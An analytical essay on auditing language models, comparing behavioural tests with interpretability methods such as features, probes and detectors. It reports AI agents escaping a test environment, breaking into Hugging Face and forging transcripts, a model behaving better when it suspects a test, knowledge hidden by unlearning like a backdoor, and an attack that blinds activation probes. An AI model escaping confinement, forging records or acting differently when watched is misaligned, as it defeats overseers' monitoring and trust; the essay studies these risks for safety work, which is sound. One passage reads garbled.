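Developers use *unlearning* to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, and judge success by whether it can still answer questions on the subject. In one study using cybersecurity questions, most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. The model still fails the test, so an auditor who relies on the test alone could mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge.

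### Finding a feature and ruling one out

An auditor can show that a model has a deceptive tendency by finding a single deceptive feature and confirming that it affects the output. Showing that the model has no such tendency requires a search that would have found one if it existed.

Tests of behaviour at least come with a formula for what a clean result is worth. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, the data are consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate of up to

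1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is about 3% for 100 trials. Getting the limit down to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a model that handles a million conversations a day could fail in ten of them.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, but expressed suspicion of a test in over 80% of them. Researchers then pushed its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. The rate of misbehaviour was between 0 and 5% with most of these directions, but reached 8 or 9% with some. Pushing along random directions had no such effect, so the absence of misbehaviour in the original trials depended partly on the model recognising the test. Anthropic's interpretation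 was that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the highest of these rates was below the previous model's, which was about 11%. Still, 3% was not a safe upper limit for a model that didn't suspect a test.

For a search inside the model, there isn't even a formula. Anthropic's researchers extracted 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. If Sonnet has a billion, the list covers about 3% of them, and an auditor who read every entry could not rule out a problem among the rest.

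An auditor can use a detector to look for one specific behaviour without a full list of the model's features, but how much the absence of an alarm shows depends on the detector's hit rate. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model hides a certain behaviour, and the detector gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless models. If it catches 95% of the models that hide the behaviour, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it catches only 30% of them, the chance falls only to 7.6%. The auditor can measure the hit rate only on models with planted behaviour, and has to assume that the detector would catch behaviour nobody planted just as often.

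Some researchers have given up on guarantees for this reason. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out", and that he doesn't expect interpretability to give the robust guarantees some people want. Barez and colleagues say that interpretability methods can themselves create risks, including false confidence from a partial or mistaken understanding. An auditor who has traced one circuit correctly may too readily assume that the rest of the model works as it should.

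### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards a complete explanation of neural networks by breaking them into readable components and describing how those components interact. On 3 December 2026 the team announced that its priorities had "shifted substantially" (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

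One reason to audit a model's features is that reading what models write is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do, and people want to know why. An investigator usually needs to know what drove one particular decision, which doesn't require a full inventory of the model's features.

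These arguments are about urgency and don't show that a complete decomposition is impossible. But they conflict with Amodei's earlier timetable, which had Anthropic aiming for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That goal is more modest than listing every feature, and the new priorities may serve it better, but the audits described above are still far from meeting it.

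Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress by experiment. It explained the change in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One commenter discussing the paper objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific breakthroughs, such as Newton's and Darwin's. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes the more practical objection that once researchers judge interpretability tools by the same scores as easier methods that never look inside the model, the tools that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they explain anything. It counts natural language autoencoders as a failure by both standards, since nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and the sentence may be invented. The Russian replies fairly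 answer part of this objection, because the descriptions led to a cause that the researchers could verify without trusting the descriptions. The objection is stronger where no such check exists, as with claims about what a model suspects.

### Testing behaviour and looking inside

People who would rely on behavioural tests alone have a good case. Behaviour causes the harm, and an outsider can test it without seeing the weights or arguing over what a feature means. In the lending example, comparing approval rates exposed the network at once. The result of the training method that worked best against sandbagging was also an ordinary test score. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, much of the value may lie in simply reading it. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that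 hosts AI models. The company's current monitoring of written reasoning wasn't running at the time, but according to OpenAI's report, as Henry quotes it, it would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

The same incident shows the weakness of relying on what models write. The outside investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and found that the agents had researched how to forge or delete them. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained successful forgeries, all small. Amodei compares judging deception by behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may teach you something but is clearly unreliable.

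Activations are harder to forge, but it can be done. Henry, who builds probes that read activations, cites an attack that reduced a probe's hit rate to zero. The attackers needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, so an auditor has reason to keep the probe secret and out of training. Methods that examine a model's internals also require its weights. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. DeepMind's team has conceded that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps.

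Nanda argues for using both because an internal check adds value if it is at least somewhat informative and its mistakes don't coincide with those of the other checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss 40% of bad models and an internal check misses 70%. If the misses are independent, only 28% of bad models get past both. If the internal check catches only models that the tests would also have caught, the figure stays at 40%.

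For a loan model, an auditor who knows which applicants belong to which group can compare the model's decisions across groups on thousands of past cases, and the model cannot recognise the test. Looking inside the model then mostly helps to explain a disparity that the comparison has already found. With a language model that can recognise a test, testing and internal inspection are more likely to fail on different cases, so inspection adds more. Sonnet 4.5 and the unlearned models both passed their tests, and researchers found the problem in each case by working on the activations or the neurons.
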